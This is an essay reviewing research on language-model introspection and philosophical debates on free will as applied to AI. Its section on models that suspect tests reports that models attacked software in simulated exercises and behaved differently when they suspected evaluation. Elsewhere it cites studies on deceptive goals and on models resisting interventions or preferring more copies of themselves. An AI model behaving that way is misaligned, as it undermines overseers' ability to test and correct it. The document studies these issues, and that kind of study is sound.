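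Ferrara raises a different worry about naming, which he calls leakage. A planted ocean pattern makes the word "ocean" more likely in whatever the model writes, including its answer to the researcher. So the model could give the correct name without any part of the network using the pattern as information about the network's own state. Leakage does not explain well why a model sometimes detects a pattern without naming it, since leakage should produce the name first. One group also removed the pattern before asking the question, and the model still detected it. The evidence for grounding is therefore stronger when the model reports that something is unusual than when it reports that the pattern is about the ocean.

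A planted concept is also an unusual event, and a model might detect it without detecting the ordinary processes behind its recommendations. Atkinson and colleagues compared the parts of a network used for choosing with those used for reporting. Their comparison is closer to what a self-explanation needs, because it concerns a preference the model really uses. However, they mainly tested models whose reports were clearly accurate (correlating with their choices at above 0.9) or clearly inaccurate (below 0.3). The findings held without these limits, but many models in everyday use probably lie in between, where a test like this is hardest to interpret.

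### Changing only the wording

A report that describes a model's state should stay the same when only the words around the question change. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested this with four models. Each model had to submit data that passed a check, but the check was rigged to reject every submission, each time for a new reason. At every step, the model had to describe its current processing state and rate how unpleasant it was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

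In half of the 80 main runs, the model could also use a tool described as clearing built-up strain and returning the system to a neutral state. The tool only sent back a message that the reset was complete. In the other runs, the model had a tool that reported that the system was working normally. The table shows the average change in the rating between the use of a tool and the next step.

| Model | After the "reset" | After the neutral tool |
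|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

The rating fell by an average of 1.17 points over all uses of the reset, although every run failed. The neutral comparison matters because the models chose when to use the tools. If they did so when their ratings were unusually high, the ratings would probably have fallen anyway. For the four models together, the rating fell 0.87 points more after the reset than in the neutral comparison, but for GPT-5.1 alone the difference could have been chance.

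Szeider then varied the tool's description and its message separately. The soothing description with a neutral message lowered the ratings by 1.29 points, about as much as the soothing description and message together. In another set of runs, he told the models to ignore soothing language and rate only their progress on the task. Gemini and Grok still gave lower ratings after the reset. Opus never used the tool under this instruction, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

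Szeider raises the main objection to his own test, which is that the description may have changed something inside the models and they then reported that change correctly. In the same way, a patient who takes a sugar pill may report less pain because she really has less pain. Szeider kept the state of the task fixed, but he asked the models about their own processing, and he had no independent measure of that.

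Another possibility, between an empty report and a placebo, is that the models believed the tool's message that their state had returned to normal, as Kate believed her therapist. Their reports would then be reasonable but not based on their actual state. Only a measurement inside the network could distinguish this from a real change. In any of these cases, a user shouldn't treat a model's report of growing confidence or fading strain as evidence that its work is going well.

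An explanation can pass this test and still be false. The robot will cite the same invented weights however politely or rudely the engineer asks. Szeider therefore treats stability as necessary for an accurate report but not sufficient. The test is easier to apply to explanations of choices than to reports of strain. A researcher can give the reset tool to a model that chooses flats for Macbeth, then check whether its choices changed along with its reported weights.

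### Hidden changes and pretended ones

Ferrara ran his own strictly controlled experiments on eight open-weight models with between half a billion and 15 billion parameters. In some runs he altered the activity at one point in the network, and in others he altered nothing. Each time he asked the model whether its computation had changed and how sure it was.

He scored the answers by how well they separated altered runs from untouched ones. For plain yes-or-no answers, the score is:

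> score = 0.5 + (*H* − *F*) ÷ 2

Here *H* is the share of altered runs in which the model answers yes, and *F* is the share of untouched runs in which it answers yes. If a model always answers yes, *H* and *F* are both 1, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing. A model that answers yes in 80 per cent of altered runs and 20 per cent of untouched ones scores 0.8.

The average score was about 0.5007, or between one and two extra yes answers per thousand altered runs, which is too few to be useful in practice. In some runs Ferrara used random disturbances to check whether a model could recognise a particular change or only general disruption. In others he gave a second copy of the model only what an outsider could see, to check what anyone could have inferred. No model's reports did better than these comparisons either.

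Ferrara checked whether the scores were low because the test couldn't detect self-knowledge or because the alteration left no trace to report. He trained one model to report this kind of alteration, and it correctly classified all 100 runs with alterations it hadn't met in training and all 100 unaltered runs. He also trained linear probes, which are simple statistical classifiers, to detect the alteration from a network's activity. The probes were right 95.8 per cent of the time for one model and 75.0 per cent for another. They made no errors at later layers, including one of the last before a model writes its answer.

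In Ferrara's models, the trace was available from the middle of the network onwards, but the models still couldn't report it. Atkinson and colleagues found that a model reports a preference better when it stores the preference in early layers. Having information in the right place seems not to be enough, though, unless the model has also learned to connect that kind of information with words.

The robot would fail in the same way. Suppose the engineer secretly removes the extra point on half of the mornings and asks the robot each day whether its program has changed. The original self-model has no entry for the point, so the robot always answers no and scores 0.5, while a technician who could read its memory would score 1.

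One of Ferrara's models, Qwen2.5-7B, also answered no on nearly every run. But it was less confident when he had altered its activity, and its confidence alone scored 0.647. Similarly, the pupils of people watching Shalom's card films responded to an influence regardless of what the people reported. The model's lower confidence might reflect general disruption rather than self-knowledge, but it shows that a model's confidence can contain information that its answers leave out. A model that has learned to answer no to strange questions about itself will score 0.5 even if it has something to report.

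The strongest objection is that the result may not generalize. The largest model had about 15 billion parameters, and Ferrara leaves open whether larger or commercial models would do better. In Atkinson's comparison of Qwen3 models, only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its trained preferences accurately. Ferrara's most precise estimate comes from 11,216 pairs of runs on only two models, while the comparison of all eight uses 508 pairs. The random disturbance had the same overall effect as the targeted one in only one model. The results are good evidence that these small models couldn't report this kind of change, but weak evidence about the models most people use.

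### When a model suspects a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere, which is becoming harder to assume. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in the institute's pre-release tests. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

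In the study of the July incident, as well as running the replays, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to note in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they would behave as their developers intend). The researchers therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

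If a model suspects it is being tested, this can affect both its behavior and its self-description, which are the two things researchers compare in an accuracy test. For example, a man might drink less in the week before seeing his doctor and tell her that he drinks very little, which is true of that week. His report would match any measurement she took, but neither would reliably show how much he drinks during the rest of the year. Likewise, a model that behaves carefully in tests and describes itself as careful may get a high accuracy score that doesn't carry over to ordinary use.

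Suspicion of being tested is also difficult to measure, because researchers mostly learn about it from the model. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs while it was working. When researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test in 45 per cent. It may have suspected a test earlier without writing so, or the question may have prompted the idea. Unwritten suspicion could have affected its behaviour during the task, but an idea prompted by the later question could not.

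Sometimes the suspicion is correct. In 89 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their replays of the incident because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the findings.

The problem is probably least serious when no answer looks better than another. A model that suspects it is being tested has an obvious reason not to attack a stranger's software, but no obvious reason to change which flat it chooses for Macbeth. Hidden-preference tests are therefore less affected by the problem, but they also reveal less about the choices that worry people most.

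### A second witness inside the network

Researchers can reduce their reliance on a model's reports about itself by reading its internal activity. Ferrara's probes did much better than the models' own reports, but he could train them only because he knew which runs he had altered. Nobody has such labels for a model's ordinary choices. Finding information in a network also doesn't show that the network used it. In Ferrara's models, the trace of the alteration was easy to read but had almost no effect on the answer.

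Other tools translate internal activity directly into text, so researchers needn't decide in advance what to look for. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. A translation can sound plausible but be wrong, so the tools need much the same tests as the models.

Two imperfect sources of evidence can be more reliable together than either is alone if they make different mistakes. Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time about whether a hint affected its answer, and a tool that reads its activity is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 56 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 6 per cent. When they agree, they are therefore right about 90 per cent of the time (0.56 ÷ 0.62).

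However, the model and the tool may make the same errors. If the tool also learned from human writing, it may give the same plausible but wrong causes as the model. Nisbett and Bellows found that readers and observers largely agreed about what had made a job applicant likeable, and both groups were wrong. Researchers can check for shared errors by planting a cause and seeing whether the model and the tool miss it in the same runs.

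## Does feeling free, or saying so, show that a choice is free?

A person or a program can accurately report a false belief. A woman who says she felt free when she ordered the soup is very probably right about the feeling, but she may not have been free. Philosophers disagree about how much the feeling counts as evidence. There is a reasonable case for giving it some weight, but only a little, and a language model's claim to be free deserves less.

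### If the belief rests on a mistake

A debunking argument challenges a belief by showing that people reached it in an unreliable way. If a man thinks his train leaves at nine because he read it in a 1987 timetable, he has no good reason to think so. Nichols argues similarly that people believe that nothing settles their choices because they overestimate what introspection can detect. He concludes that this intuition "counts for nothing" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

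As the reviewer points out, though, Nichols offers no direct objection to libertarianism, and people might really make undetermined choices. He can say that their intuition is a bad reason to believe they do, but not that they lack free will. A libertarian with other reasons for her view is little affected. But she has to explain why anyone should try to show that the intuition is right if it comes from where Nichols says it does.

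The argument is also only as good as Nichols's account of how people reach the belief, which his surveys with Kozuch only partly support.

Nichols doesn't want people to stop blaming wrongdoers. He thinks blame and moral anger hardly depend on the belief that choices are undetermined, so they can continue without it. He also accepts two uses of the term "free will", and thinks we have free will in only one of them.

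### What a true experience could establish

Capes argues in *Libertarianism and Agentive Experience* that even if introspection is reliable and the woman correctly perceives that nothing settled her order, her experience would not support libertarianism over its rivals. It could show at most that one of her choices was undetermined, which many compatibilists can accept. Whether free will requires undetermined choices is a question for philosophical argument, and Capes doubts that anyone could experience the answer.

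Capes thinks the feeling of choosing freely gives some support to the claim that people have free will. A man who sees an apple has a reason to believe that an apple is in front of him, although he can't see the genes that make it one. In the same way, Capes argues, someone who feels that she chose freely has a reason to believe that she did, even if she can't perceive everything that free will requires. Other evidence could outweigh this reason, and having it doesn't amount to knowing that she is free.

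Following Spinoza, the sceptic Derk Pereboom objects that people would feel the same if hidden causes determined all their choices. Carl Hempel gave the example of a timid man who makes a speech because a hypnotist has told him to, and who feels completely free. Capes replies that evidence can be good even when it could mislead. An animal that looks like a zebra is probably a zebra, even though a mule with painted stripes would look the same. The timid man should distrust his feeling because he knows about the hypnotist, but most people have no such reason to distrust theirs.

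Feeling free is weak evidence of free will, because sceptics also expect people to feel free. Looking like a zebra, by contrast, can be strong evidence of being one. If half the animals in a reserve are zebras, and 95 per cent of the zebras but only 1 per cent of the others look like zebras, then an animal that looks like one has a 99 per cent chance of being one (0.95 ÷ 0.96). But if people would feel free in 95 per cent of their choices with free will and in 90 per cent without it, someone who started out 50 per cent confident that they have free will should become only 51 per cent confident after feeling free (0.95 ÷ 1.85).

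Capes could reject this calculation, because he thinks we should trust an experience until we have a reason not to, and he knows of no compelling evidence that determinism is true of human behaviour. But the experiments with magicians give a modest reason for doubt. Most of Olson's spectators felt free even though the magician had arranged which card they would pick. Feeling free is evidently a poor sign that no one has interfered, though most choices aren't made under a magician's influence.

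### Freedom as an ability

Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even if something settled it, because freedom consists in what a person is able to do. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) takes this approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A judge treats someone who planned a crime differently from someone who did harm while sleepwalking. The judge wants to know whether the defendant could consider the options and control what he did, not whether he broke the laws of nature or formed his own character from nothing. The ability to choose how to choose, which Johnson-Laird describes, could be added to these abilities.

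People keep these abilities when they find out what caused their choices. Dennett's example is Martin Luther, who refused to withdraw his criticism of the Church and supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Luther presumably knew why he refused, and Dennett still counts the choice as free. List agrees that it was free, but he thinks Luther could have given in and was unwilling to abandon his values. This is close to McCarthy's "I can, but I won't".

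If compatibilists are right, the feeling of having options is a fairly good guide to whether we have them, since people who feel they could have a salad can usually get one by ordering it. The feeling is sometimes wrong, as when a woman feels she could leave a room because she doesn't know that someone has locked the door.

Sceptics can accept that people have all these abilities, but they deny that the abilities are enough to make anyone deserve blame. They often argue from cases of manipulation. Peter van Inwagen imagined Martians who put a device in every baby's brain that determines each decision the person will ever make. Someone with this device still weighs her options, acts on her reasons and feels free, but most people would hesitate to blame her. Her genes and upbringing could determine her decisions just as firmly, and she didn't choose those either, so the sceptic asks why she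 should deserve blame in that case if she doesn't when she has the device. Leaving her decisions partly to chance wouldn't make her any more deserving of blame, because she doesn't control chance either.

Nichols, drawing on research by Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw, replies that people excuse her because someone else is controlling her. Many compatibilists also think that a manipulator differs from an ordinary cause. His reply may well explain how people react to the Martians, but it doesn't show that they are right to react differently to genes, since her own control over her decisions is the same in both cases. Her feeling of freedom can't show whether they are right either, because she has it in both cases.

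### Does decision theory need free will?

List (2024), in *Decision theory presupposes free will*, argues for free will without relying on the feeling of being free. He points out that the theory of rational choice distinguishes what an agent can do from what it would be rational to do. If the woman could only ever have ordered the soup, advising her to order it would be pointless, and she couldn't follow advice to order the salad.

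Suppose Alice takes an apple from a bowl and Bob takes a banana. An economist explains this by saying that they had the same options but different preferences. If Alice could only have taken the apple and Bob only the banana, they never had the same options, and the economist would have to say that she studies which of several imaginary options is the real one. List concludes that our best explanations of behaviour assume free will, and that this gives us a provisional reason to believe in it, the same sort of reason physicists have to believe in gravity.

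The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa agrees that rational choice requires people to think of themselves as free, but he calls this freedom an illusion. In his example, a man who knows himself well knows that he won't jump out of the window, yet he has to treat jumping as possible to reject it. Christian List replies that a predictable choice can still be free. List's friends can predict that he won't order wine because he doesn't drink alcohol, but he could still order it.

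Much depends on what "could" means here. McCarthy's Greedy John compares two options even though his program determines which one he will take, so the theory can describe a chooser in a deterministic world. List requires more than a program that compares options. He argues that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe an agent. Suppose two detailed brain states both count as "hungry, and fond of soup and salad", but one leads to soup and the other to salad. Only one order is possible given the full brain state, but both are possible given only the hunger and the tastes. List thinks the second kind of possibility is what matters for free will, because choices exist only at that level.

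A sceptic will say that List has created the alternatives by leaving out the details that settle the choice, which is the mistake Spinoza thought everyone makes. List answers that the simpler description doesn't just reflect ignorance, because even if we knew what every neuron was doing, we would still explain why a committee member raised her arm by saying she intended to vote yes. This is a good defence of describing people as choosers, but it doesn't show that the woman could have had the salad if everything had been exactly as it was, which is what the sceptic denies.

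### Minsky's stubborn machines

Minsky ended his 1965 paper by writing that we shouldn't be surprised if intelligent machines are as confused and stubborn about free will as people are, because they too would have to describe themselves using incomplete self-models. He added that the strength of a person's or machine's conviction about such things is evidence only of how they model themselves.

He was right about strength of conviction, at least for explanations of choices. Johansson and Hall's participants explained choices they hadn't made about as confidently as choices they had. A self-model can still be accurate, as it was for most people choosing homes in Morris's study, and then what someone believes about herself is also evidence about her. But nobody can check her belief that she has free will against her choices in the same way.

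In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) tested what language models say about a related subject, consciousness, by asking models from three families more than a hundred questions. The models consistently attributed consciousness to humans and denied having it themselves. Classifiers that read the models' internal activity gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. However, *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that models claim experiences when prompts direct them to their own processing. Differences between the models may explain part of the difference in results, but a claim that depends on the prompt isn't the stubborn conviction Minsky expected.

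### Lloyd's four questions

Lloyd thinks that a machine could come to believe in its own free will for the same reason people do, which is that it can't predict its decisions in general. He proposes a short test that a person or machine gives itself:

1. Am I a decider, something that takes in information, processes it and produces a decision?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
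3. Can I simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

According to Lloyd, anything that honestly answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last will probably believe it has free will. A thermostat fails the test because it is too simple to model itself, but he thinks a phone's operating system could pass. The answers must be honest because a trivial machine could reply yes, yes, yes and no to any four questions. Lloyd says we needn't believe such a machine if it then claims to be free.

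Lloyd's fourth question, which asks whether people can predict their own decisions, is too broad. Lloyd writes that anyone who answers yes to all four questions is lying, but people with settled habits, such as a man who always has porridge, can truthfully say that they predict some of their decisions.

An operating system might meet every condition of Lloyd's test and still have nothing in its self-model about freedom. On the missing-model account, to believe it is free, it would also have to expect to find the causes of its decisions and refuse to attribute those decisions to chance. Lloyd designed the test to explain why a decider might believe it is free, not to show that it is. We would learn even less from a language model's answers, because Lloyd published the answers that count as passing.

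### Judging a machine from the outside

In List's view, a system has free will if it acts on something like beliefs and goals, it has alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and goals control what it does. He thinks we should accept that a system meets these conditions if describing it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour better than other descriptions do. His approach to AI therefore doesn't depend on what a system says about itself.

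He doesn't require the system to be unpredictable, but *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* (Sanchis, 2018) does. Sanchis counts an agent as free if it can make a predictable choice and then immediately replace it with a random one. An engineer could give the delivery robot free will in this sense by adding a random number generator, so the standard seems too easy to meet.

List's standard excludes thermostats and chess computers, because we can explain them at least as well without mentioning choice. It could include a system so complex that no other explanation is practical. The philosopher Frank Martela argued in 2025 that some AI agents already qualify. His examples were Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play the game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he thinks we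 have to assume that such agents have free will in order to understand and predict them, and he calls this "functional" free will. In his abstract, which appears in Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care's *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), he adds that this kind of free will doesn't imply consciousness or a power to alter physical chains of causes.

Minsky remarked that nobody who thoroughly understands a machine feels any urge to attribute volition to it, which suggests an objection. If Voyager is free because people can explain it only in terms of goals, better tools for reading neural networks could make it unfree without changing anything about Voyager. List can answer that the explanation in terms of goals might still be the best one, even for someone who had all the others. The objection is a bigger problem for Martela, because he argues that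 this explanation is the only viable one.

A second objection is that the goals may not be the system's own. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a 2026 paper on language models, argues that a model given a deceptive goal by its prompt can behave exactly like a model with such a goal of its own, and that no existing experiment on deception can distinguish the two. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, adds that a model doesn't commit itself to what it writes, and that picking words partly at random isn't choosing. He is right about randomness, but List and Martela don't rely on it. A goal's origin can't by itself settle whether the goal is the system's own, since people don't choose their first goals either.

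Other critics object that AI systems act only when someone prompts them. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, which is still an agent when it is awake. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports that when researchers ran agents without a task, some models always set about producing things, while others always investigated their own nature. This shows that a model can settle on an activity nobody assigned, though somebody still had to start it.

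The most practical objection concerns blame. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* argues that List's conditions describe only autonomy, and that calling it free will would let developers say that the system made the decision and they didn't. On this view, real free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals, which depends on consciousness and emotions such as guilt. Part of the evidence is that people attribute free will to robots only if they assume the robots are conscious, but this shows only how people use the idea of free will, not what free will requires. List himself says that moral responsibility requires more than his three conditions, so the disagreement is partly about what the term "free will" should mean. But the worry about developers is reasonable, especially as Martela suggests that responsibility may move from the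 developer to the AI agent.

### Why a language model's claim is weaker evidence

List points out that an agent could have free will without any experience of it, or have the experience without free will. We can usually assume that a person who says she feels free does feel something, but that assumption is doubtful for a language model.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons for discounting what models say about their inner lives. Models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of inner life, so a model's description needn't have any connection to the model itself. And the same model can play a character who claims to be conscious or one who denies it. Both reasons also apply to claims about freedom. A model trained on centuries of people insisting that they could have done otherwise would probably write the same thing whatever was happening inside it. Its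 denials are no better evidence, because developers can train a model to make them.

Training can also change what a model takes itself to be. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models on statements about what they were, then tested them in situations the statements didn't mention. The self-concept a model learned affected which interventions it resisted and whether it preferred to have more copies of itself. So even when a model's actions are consistent with its claims about itself, the actions and the claims may both come from something its developers told it.

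People, like language models, learn to talk about free will from others, so the difference between them is one of degree. But a person can notice that she is hesitating between two dishes before anyone gives her a theory about it. Nobody has shown that a language model's claims of freedom start from anything similar.

### Varying what a system knows about its choice

To test whether claims of free choice come from a gap in the self-model, researchers could make three copies of a model that has hidden preferences about flats. They would teach the first copy the true weights behind its choices, the second a false but equally detailed explanation, and the third nothing. They would have to check that all three still chose the same flats.

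The researchers could ask each copy how often it would pick the other flat if it faced the same choice a hundred times with everything the same. If they remove all randomness, the right answer is "never". This is a better question than "Was your choice free?", which would mostly test what the copies had read. They could also ask whether the copy could have picked the other flat if it had preferred to. Asking each copy both questions about another model's choices would show whether any change in its answers was specific to questions about itself.

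| Where the claims come from | What should happen when a copy learns an explanation |
|---|---|
| A gap in the self-model | It becomes less likely to say that the choice could have gone differently with everything the same |
| A list of available options | It still says that it could have picked the other flat if it had preferred to |
| Imitation of human writing | Its answers depend on the wording of the question, not on what it knows about the cause |

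The false explanation is the most informative part. If the copy claims to be free because it lacks an explanation of how it chooses, a false explanation should reduce those claims as much as a true one, because either would supply what was missing. If only the true explanation reduced them, the copy would have to be comparing the explanation with something about how it really chooses.

There seems to be no published experiment of this kind. In the closest one, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. With no further interference, the model normally answered that the word was an accident. But when he planted the word's concept in the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model answered that it had meant to write the word and gave a made-up reason. He also planted unrelated concepts to check that the effect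 didn't come from the interference alone.

Lindsey's result resembles that of Wegner and Wheatley's shared-mouse experiment. In both cases, an earlier "thought" that fits the action makes the agent more likely to claim the action as its own. Lindsey's result therefore concerns the sense of having caused an action, not the sense that nothing determined it. Lindsey could test for the sense that nothing determined it by asking the model, with and without the planted concept, whether it might have written a different word in exactly the same circumstances.
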